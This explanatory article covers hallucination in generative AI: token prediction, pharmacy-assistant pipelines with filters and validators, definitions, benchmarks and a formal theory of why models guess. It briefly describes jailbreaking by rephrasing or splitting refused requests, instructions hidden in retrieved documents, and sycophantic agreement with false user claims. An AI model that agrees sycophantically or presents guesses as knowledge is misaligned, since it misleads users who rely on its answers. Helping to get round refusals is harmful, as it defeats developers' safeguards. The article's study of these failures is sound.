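# Hallucination, Jailbreaking and Output Validation in Generative AI, and the Formal Oversight Proposed to Reduce Their Risks

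## How a generative model answers and where its answers can be checked

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Large language models produce the text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

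Generative models are known to hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements, and to be vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which users find inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Output validation means deciding whether an output meets a stated requirement before anyone uses it. Because current models are prone to both failures, the people who build, sell and regulate them use automatic checkers, human reviewers and formal oversight (formal meaning documented procedures with named roles, rather than mathematical proof). What each check can catch depends partly on where it sits between the question and the answer.

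### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is a single token, and "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word, so 1,000 words take up roughly 1,300 tokens. Developers fix the vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens, before they train the model.

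Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. After "So long and thanks for", their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A small program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "all", the program adds "all" to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer version, and the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps, adding one token at a time, until it draws a marker that ends the text.

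The model gives $P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$, the probability of the $i$-th token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a longer passage is the product of these probabilities. Here "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, so about two runs in three will continue the same five words differently.

The rule for drawing a continuation can vary. Google's course *Introduction to Large Language Models* mentions two options, always taking the most likely continuation or picking at random among those above some probability threshold. Many systems also have a temperature setting, and low values make the output more repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the most likely continuation is false, a low temperature will produce the same falsehood nearly every time.

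A model also answers questions by predicting the next token. If it is given the text "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", "Charles" should be a very likely next token, and once that is appended, "Darwin" follows. The program never looks up who wrote the book. It produces the right name because training made that name the probable continuation, and it would produce a wrong name in the same way, in equally smooth prose. The United Nations panel describes this as an asymmetry in which fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. It adds that users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability, which is risky with this kind of model.

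### Where the probabilities come from

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model acquires a lot of knowledge by learning to predict. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The square root of 4 is 2", where predicting the last token requires some arithmetic. Another of their examples requires knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A third, "The professor said that he", shows how a model can learn to assume that professors are male. The weights also absorb other errors and prejudices in the training text.

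The result is a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. Developers first train it on example instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), then reward it for outputs that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For mathematics and code, where a program can often test the answer, they can reward correctness directly. Refusals also come mostly from post-training, when developers train the model to decline harmful requests and to withstand attacks they write themselves.

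Post-training changes a model's weights and therefore the probabilities of its tokens, but the model still generates text token by token. It produces refusals this way too, and training has made them very probable after certain kinds of request. Many current models also generate a "chain of thought", intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer, in the same way, and this often improves the answer.

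### The system around the model

Almost everyone uses a generative model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Liu uses the engineers' term "harness" for everything in such a system except the model. A request also involves several parties. Anthropic, which develops Claude, distinguishes itself from the operators who build products on its model and from the end users of those products.

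In this invented example, a pharmacy chain has built an assistant on a model it rents from an AI developer. The chain is the operator, and its customers are the users. A customer asks, "How long do I have to wait between two doses of paracetamol?" The product leaflet gives a minimum of four hours. The request then passes through these stages.

1. An input filter scans the message before it reaches the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual order of checks in production: a cheap filter of fixed patterns, then a second model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, then validators for business rules and output format. The first two can already run here, on the customer's words. They can stop a forbidden request. They can do nothing about a false answer, because no answer exists yet.
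2. The system assembles the text that the model will continue. The chain's own instructions come first (the system prompt, which the customer normally doesn't see), followed by the leaflet, which a search component has retrieved, and the customer's question. All of it has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Checks at this point concern the documents. Is this the right leaflet, and the current one? Has anyone hidden instructions in it, the trick known as prompt injection?
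3. The model generates tokens. Some of them may form a tool call, a structured request such as a search of a drug database. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the context, and generation resumes. Software can vet the call before running it, and a monitor can scan the chain of thought, or even the model's internal computations, for warning signs.
4. An output filter and any validators process the draft. They let it through, block it, rewrite it or trigger another attempt. Here, for the first time, there is a complete answer to compare with the leaflet. Many validators test only its form, however, and Sharpton and colleagues point out that a fabricated value can fit a required format perfectly. "2 hours" is a well-formed interval.
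5. A pharmacist may review the answer, with the power to change or reject it. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* recommends this division of labour for prescriptions: the model does a first screening, and the pharmacist validates its output and keeps the final decision. In chat it is harder to arrange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives chat applications with millions of users as a case where decisions come too fast for a human in the loop, so a busy chain would probably have to choose which answers a pharmacist sees.
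6. The answer goes to the customer and a record of the exchange goes into a log. A check of the log comes too late to stop this answer, but it is how the chain would find out that the leaflet was out of date and that other customers had received the same wrong interval.

The retrieved leaflet gives the model a better source than its training text, but the model can still misstate what the leaflet says. Sharpton and colleagues therefore argue that tools move the verification problem without removing it. Someone now has to check that the right source was retrieved and that the model read it correctly, instead of checking only the model's recall.

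Tests of a model alone are a poor guide to the product. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a deployed system can behave quite differently from the model inside it, because filters block, rewrite and retry. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, MEDIC, which they built for Amazon Pharmacy to turn prescribers' notes into directions for patients. A small language model extracts the dose, the frequency and the other components. Fixed rules, written with pharmacists, halt the process if, for example, the frequency is missing or a component conflicts with the drug database. A technician sees whatever MEDIC suggests, and a pharmacist verifies the directions that the technician enters.

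The team compared MEDIC with a language model that had learned from 1.5 million past directions and had no such rules. On the roughly 80% of 1,200 test prescriptions where MEDIC's rules let it proceed, the other model made fewer of the errors a pharmacist would later have to catch, 0.58 times as many as MEDIC. Over all 1,200, it made 1.51 times as many, because it kept producing confident directions for the hard cases in which MEDIC stopped. When MEDIC stops, however, a technician must write the directions without a suggestion. These models are old and small, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

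In live use, MEDIC cut near-misses, which are errors that staff catch and correct before they reach a patient, by 33%. This figure excludes errors that the pharmacist also overlooked, so it does not directly measure how many of those there were.

### Who wants the failure

Nobody involved in the paracetamol question wants a wrong answer. It would harm the customer and embarrass the chain or get it sued, and the developer trained the model to avoid it. A hallucination is unintended, but a jailbreak is a failure that the user, the person the system exists to serve, is trying to cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies fabricated information under malfunctions and deliberate misuse under malicious use.

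The distinction affects whether past failures can be used to predict future ones. The chain can estimate the model's hallucination rate by having pharmacists check a random batch of ordinary answers for false ones, and can expect a similar rate next week if the model and the mix of questions stay the same. A count of last week's jailbreaks can't be used this way, because the people behind them react to the checks. A user whose request is refused can rephrase it or split it into smaller steps that look more innocent, and can tell others what worked.

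Output validation means catching hallucinated or jailbroken content in a model's output. One draft answer can contain both. For example, a user who tricks the assistant into explaining how to get a controlled drug may receive an explanation that is also wrong.

Pharmacy customers already encounter errors that nobody tried to cause. Alfred (2026), in *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, spoke to nearly a dozen customers of Kinney Drugs, a chain in Vermont and New York that had introduced an AI assistant for prescription refills. They reported a range of problems since the rollout, including incorrect refill requests. One customer approved the refills an AI voice proposed by telephone because she assumed she had run out, and ended up with four bottles of something she takes twice a week. These accounts can't establish how often errors occur, and some of the trouble may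 come from the telephone and records software rather than a language model. That distinction hardly matters to the customer, because the system as a whole made the mistake.

Suppose the invented chain's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and 2% of them, or 200, contain a false statement when they leave the model. Nothing in their wording sets these 200 apart from the rest. Suppose also that a few users try to get information the assistant should refuse to give, such as how to obtain a controlled drug without a prescription.

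The volume is realistic. Loblaw, the Canadian retailer that owns the Shoppers Drug Mart pharmacies, launched a health chatbot in September 2026. The chatbot draws its medication information from product monographs, and customers can link it to their pharmacy records. According to CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026), the company counted more than 100,000 questions in the first week, or over 14,000 a day. The 2% is a round number that no one has measured. For scale, Pais and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that supports a 1.5% dispensing error rate in community pharmacies, although handing over the wrong tablets and getting a sentence wrong in a chat are different events and may not do the same harm.

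## What counts as a hallucination

The 2% rate of false answers assumed for the pharmacy assistant would change if the chain's pharmacists defined "false" more strictly or counted sentences instead of answers. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of hallucination. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of the word. They also cite an audit of 103 papers, combined with a survey of 171 practitioners, that found a gap between researchers' definitions and what users experience.

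A hallucination can be defined as a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by a source the model was told to use. This definition describes only the output, not what happened inside the model, partly for convenience, since the people who grade answers can rarely examine the model's internal workings.

### Errors that look similar

A model can make an ordinary mistake without stating anything false. If a customer writes in Spanish and the assistant replies in English, the reply is unhelpful but may be accurate. Arithmetic errors are harder to classify. "Four 500 mg tablets contain 2,500 mg" is plausible and false, so it meets the definition, but many people would call it a miscalculation and reserve "hallucination" for things the model made up. A test that includes arithmetic will therefore give a different hallucination rate from one that doesn't.

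Researchers disagree about whether outdated facts count as hallucinations. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that they don't. For example, someone might have learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once correct. Xu reserves the term for false memorisation, where the output contradicts something in the training data, and false generalisation, where the model wrongly extends a pattern to a case the training data didn't cover. This distinction is useful to anyone fixing errors, because a newer document usually fixes an outdated fact. But a grader who has only the answer and a current source can't tell why the answer is wrong. Tests that work this way count outdated facts as errors, and so does the two-part definition if the model presents them as current.

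To lie is to say something you believe is false, intending to deceive. The text of a false answer doesn't show whether a language model did this, or whether the idea of lying even applies to one. Müller and colleagues mention a philosophical argument by Hicks and co-authors that "hallucination" is the wrong word because the model is indifferent to truth, and so neither lies nor misperceives.

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. Suppose a customer writes, "It's two hours between doses, right?" and the assistant says yes, when the correct interval is four hours. The answer is false, so it counts as a hallucination. The same model might well have answered a neutral question correctly, so a test made up of neutral questions would miss the problem. Müller and colleagues cite work that documented sycophancy in five deployed assistants, and trace it to post-training, because human raters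 prefer responses that agree with them.

Requested fiction doesn't count. A bedtime story about a magic cough syrup makes no claim about cough syrup.

### The world and the source

Researchers call agreement with the world factuality and agreement with a supplied source faithfulness, and an answer can have one without the other. Suppose the paracetamol leaflet has a misprint and gives the minimum interval as two hours. An assistant that repeats "two hours" is faithful but wrong, while one that answers "four hours" from its training is right but unfaithful. If the chain's engineers grade answers against the leaflet, they will accept the first answer, which is dangerous, and reject the second, which is safe.

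Surveys also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which come from internal inconsistency, from extrinsic ones, which add unsupported outside information. Müller and colleagues point out that all these categories are limited because they classify text by its relation to some reference and ignore the reader. A false claim that a customer notices and discounts gets the same label as one the customer acts on.

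Some organisations avoid the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a vivid perception with no outside stimulus, and a language model doesn't perceive anything when it answers a question. The US standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" for the same kind of answer in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. Doctors use that term for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented details, without intending to deceive anyone. It is arguably a closer fit, since a model also writes fluently about subjects its training barely covered, but it is still a metaphor from human illness.

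### Hard cases

An answer can be right and still contain a hallucination. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the customer to wait four hours but cites a journal article that doesn't exist. A grader who compares only the interval with an answer key will mark the whole answer correct. To catch the false citation, a grader has to split the answer into separate claims, as a method called FActScore does, and check each one.

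Users seem to be aware of this weakness. Müller and colleagues asked 193 people without professional AI experience to write their own prompts in a session designed to elicit hallucinations, and to rate the answers from −1 to +1. They rated factual accuracy 0.34 on average and the verifiability of sources only 0.18. Nobody checked the answers, so these figures are impressions of reliability, not a hallucination rate.

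A real court case that the model misdescribes is harder to catch than an invented one, and lawyers have filed both kinds with courts. If the output gives the right name and year but reverses the court's decision, a checker that tests only whether citations exist will miss the error. The description is factually false, and if the judgment was in the model's context, it is also unfaithful to that text.

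A correct guess isn't a hallucination, even though the same process could have produced one. Xu illustrates this with a curve drawn through training examples. Between the examples, the curve gives outputs that may or may not match the facts, and the learner can't distinguish the two during training. If a model blindly picks which of four firms makes an obscure drug, it will be right a quarter of the time, and a test will score those guesses the same as knowledge.

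A summary can also add a fact that is true but missing from its source. Suppose a pharmacist asks for a summary of a doctor's note, and the summary mentions that the patient has high blood pressure. The patient does have it, but the doctor never wrote it down. This summary fails the faithfulness part of the definition, and I think most pharmacists would want it to, because it would lead them to falsely believe that the doctor had recorded the condition. In a chat about cold remedies, by contrast, hardly anyone would object to an extra true sentence.

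Omissions mostly fall outside the definition. CyberScoop reported that in 2026 tests of voting answers in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the error rates of both models had dropped to zero, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primary races for governor 88.9% of the time. An incomplete list contains no false statement if every name on it is correct and the model doesn't present it as complete, but it could still leave a voter unaware of a candidate.

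### What to divide by

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, for example by answering "I don't know". Its error rate is 30% when measured over all the questions, 33% over the 90 it answered, and 75% over the 40 it did not answer correctly.

All three figures are legitimate, and they can rank models differently. Model A in the table is the one just described, and models B and C are also invented.

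| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% | 30 |
| B | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 8% | 80% | 82 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 17% | 1% | 4 |

B is much better than A for nearly any purpose, but it has the worse figure in the column showing 75% and 80%. That column measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and B almost always makes one up. C does very well on this measure because it declines to answer nearly every question. A customer who has just received an answer should care about the share of given answers that are wrong, since that is the chance that this one is wrong. Plain accuracy scores an abstention the same as a false answer, which rewards guessing. Xu also objects to this, because "I don't know" differs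 from the true answer but isn't simply a wrong one.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts answers or statements. If the pharmacy assistant's 10,000 daily answers contain five statements each, and the 200 bad answers contain one false statement each, 2% of answers contain a false statement but only 0.4% of statements are false.

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) counts false facts per answer. Monperrus, a computer scientist who isn't widely known, asked a range of models for his biography and checked each answer himself. Thirteen models made no false claims, while the worst, gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten. But gpt-oss-20b also wrote the longest biography, about eight times the length of the shortest, which came from gpt-5-nano and contained no errors. Another model replied that no widely recognised person had that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct, but counts it as a different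 kind of failure because it told the user nothing. The ranking is weak evidence because it is based on one person and one prompt, but the results show that a count per answer can depend heavily on how much the model writes.

### Tests of recall and faithfulness

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know without being given the answer. Its 6,000 questions, which an AI agent generated from academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. The main score is right answers minus wrong answers, as in the last column of the table. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. This is similar to the 75% figure for Model A, except that the denominator also includes partly correct answers.

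Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and abstained or answered partly on about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right, not among all its answers.

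Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so its wrong answers can't exceed 4% of all questions. But it also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. The top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Gemini's is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. Which model is better for a pharmacy depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The net score lets one right answer cancel one wrong answer, which I doubt a pharmacist would accept.

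A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. It may have declined most of the questions, as Model C does.

The best net score has risen quickly. In November 2025 it was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later led the first version with 44, and the best score on the October 2026 revision is 67. The revision doesn't explain the rise, because it removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. Models also show little sign of having memorised the published questions, since scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models. However, these results concern recall, whereas the pharmacy's assistant is given a leaflet to work from.

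Tests of faithfulness compare the output with supplied documents. Müller and colleagues describe RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved text with the hallucinated passages marked, and HHEM, a classifier trained to judge whether text is faithful to its source. They take the existence of RAGTruth as evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination without removing it. Artificial Analysis applies a strict version of this test to legal work. Its Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 sets 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and checks each piece of work against the task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Tests like this don't check whether the documents are right, so a model could pass while repeating an error in them.

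### Microbes that don't exist

Another approach is to ask about something that doesn't exist, so that any claim to know about it must be false. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, invented 200 names for bacteria. Fifty were pairs of English words such as "Amber Field", fifty were made-up Latin, and the other hundred combined a real genus or species name with an invented one. The team asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to respond "NA" if the name wasn't a real or recognised species.

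Overall, 33.6% of the 11,399 responses claimed some knowledge of a species that doesn't exist. The rate ran from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, with gpt-5 at 2.5%. Prompt wording also changed the rate a lot for some models. For llama-3-8b-instruct, it was 98% with the shortest prompt and 74% with the most detailed one.

This is good evidence that models differ enormously in how readily they admit ignorance, but weaker evidence about false facts, because the models didn't have to describe the invented microbes and a rating of "limited" counted as a hallucination just as "extensive" did. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly. gpt-5-nano may have leaned in that direction, since it chose "NA" for real species about twice as often as other models did. The ratings were still somewhat informative, as average accuracy on real species rose from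 72.6% where models claimed limited knowledge to 79.7% where they claimed extensive knowledge. Newer models have since replaced most of the 57, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Questions about voting

Voting questions are closer to ordinary use, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) tested seven AI platforms before the US midterm elections and reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers asked questions exactly as Google's autocomplete suggested them. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

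Only 5.9% of the logistics answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Across all question types, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. So someone citing this project could give a failure rate of 5%, 6%, 11% or 14%, depending on which questions they include and what they count as a failure.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test that found an even wider gap. Nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% is not a hallucination rate in any usual sense, because it includes answers that failed only on bias or sourcing.

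Abstention also complicates the voting figures. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. A platform that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to be wrong, so an error rate over all questions would understate how often its Spanish answers are wrong.

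In its own earlier test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Those figures don't measure how often the answers were right. A one-in-three error rate on voting logistics is also weak evidence about Claude's answers in general. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app are specifically about elections or voting.

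## Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, none in the right season, when it should have said it didn't know.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, gives the most developed explanation of such errors. Its argument has three premises.

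1. Generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from plausible falsehoods.
2. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true from false unless its training text contained the answer.
3. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who try to raise their scores end up rewarding guesses.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a pretrained model will hallucinate even if every sentence it learned from was true. Premise 3 is about why post-training hasn't eliminated the problem.

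### Generating and recognising valid text

Suppose someone shows a model a series of texts and asks whether each one is valid. Half are true texts from the same source as the training data, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without any extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text if the probability is above a fixed threshold and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call the task "is-it-valid", and they proved that a model's score on it limits how rarely the model can generate errors:

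$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $E$ is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and $|E|$ is how many there are. $V$ and $|V|$ are the same for valid texts, which include "I don't know".
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a text in $E$.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the fraction of the test that the model gets wrong when its threshold is $1/|E|$.
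- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates one of them and how often one turns up in the training source.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. Suppose the model accepts a false text. The $|E|$ false texts together make up half the test, so each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. The model accepts a text only if it generates that text with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that share. Wrongly accepted texts therefore add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

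Suppose the true texts the model rejects make up a fraction $m$ of the training source. They then make up $m/2$ of the test. The model must assign texts below the threshold a total probability within $\delta$ of $m$. True texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $m - \delta - |V|/|E|$, falls on false texts. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

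If a birthday never appears in the training text, and people in this source always state birthdays and never say they don't know them, the model's best calibrated option is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. There are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

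A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows this. Such a model still gets half the test wrong, but its $\delta$ is 1 because its only reply never occurs in the source, so the bound falls below zero. The theorem shows that a model must be badly calibrated to avoid errors on facts it can't learn.

Pretraining, however, tends to make a model calibrated. Developers adjust the model to minimise the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower this average, and training tends to find such simple improvements. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the improvement available per unit of rescaling, so it should be small once training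 has settled. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so a post-trained model can become less calibrated and, in principle, hallucinate less.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Large pretrained models rarely misspell a word or forget to close a bracket, but they do get facts such as birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes the difference to patterns in the data. Spelling follows rules that appear millions of times. A person's birthday can't be predicted from their name or job, so a model can learn it only from training text that states it.

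Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a source a sample has missed, which can be used to estimate how many such facts a model will lack. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The estimated chance that the next such statement is about somebody new is then 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The probability that the next example is one the sample lacks is called the missing mass. The reasoning is that if many items have appeared just once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet.

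Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. For facts with no pattern, they proved that with at least 99% probability any training method gives a model with

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

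Here $E_c$ is the set of false answers to question $c$, so for birthdays the second term is 2/364. Their summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full formula gives a lower floor. With perfect calibration, it is about 18% for 100 million training examples and under 8% for 1 million, because the estimate is less certain with fewer examples.

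The model's errors need not be on the singletons, which it may well have memorised. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a simple learner that remembers every answer it has seen and guesses only about people it hasn't, and its error rate is also close to the singleton rate. The singletons only indicate how many people are missing from the training data. Nothing in training depended on the missing people's birthdays, so the proof can treat those dates as if they were chosen after training, and no method can do better than chance at guessing a date that hasn't been chosen yet.

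Adding "I don't know" to the training text does little to reduce hallucination. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the writers of that text did, and they wrote "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, which have no particular connection to the gaps in the model's.

The interval between paracetamol doses appears on thousands of web pages, so this argument implies no meaningful minimum error rate for the pharmacy assistant on that question. The same is true for capital cities. The argument matters more for the dose of a rarely prescribed drug or a branch's opening hours on a public holiday.

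The singleton rate also fails to explain many hallucinations. Authors publicise their books and articles, so references to them should rarely be singletons, yet fabricated references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute errors in counting letters to poor models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contained the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count.

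### Why training hasn't removed the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, and developers have reduced hallucination a good deal this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that matter most to developers discourage abstaining. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply can score 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

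Under plain right-or-wrong scoring, a guess can only help. A penalty changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability $q$ expects $q - (1-q)L$ points from answering. This is above zero when

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

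For example, a customer might ask how long to wait between doses of paracetamol when the search component has failed to find the leaflet. Based on its training alone, the model might assign an 80% probability to "four hours". With the leaflet, it would assign 97%. If the model abstained, it would refer the customer to a pharmacist.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | Expected score at 80% | Expected score at 97% |
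|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.00 | 0.70 |

If the chain considers a wrong interval nine times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should answer only when it has the leaflet and otherwise refer the customer. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone would prefer one that answers in both cases.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead, as two of OpenAI's smaller models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions. When both models were told that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from its willingness to abstain,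 not from knowing less.

The main experiment, in February 2026, used the same questions and four frontier models. The team added a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They scored the models first without telling them the scoring rule, then with the rule stated in the question. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

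| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

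When the rule was hidden, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9% but also lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

The results support using penalties more clearly than they support stating them. The check helped all four models even when the rule was hidden and the penalty was 1. The gain with a stated rule and no penalty came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers, because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty. Stating the rule did help on its own, raising all four scores when the penalty was 1 and there was no check. Grok 4's score rose the most, from 0.02 to 0.22.

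At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, but a negative score means that over a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. The models were therefore overconfident, even though the question spelled out the scoring rule.

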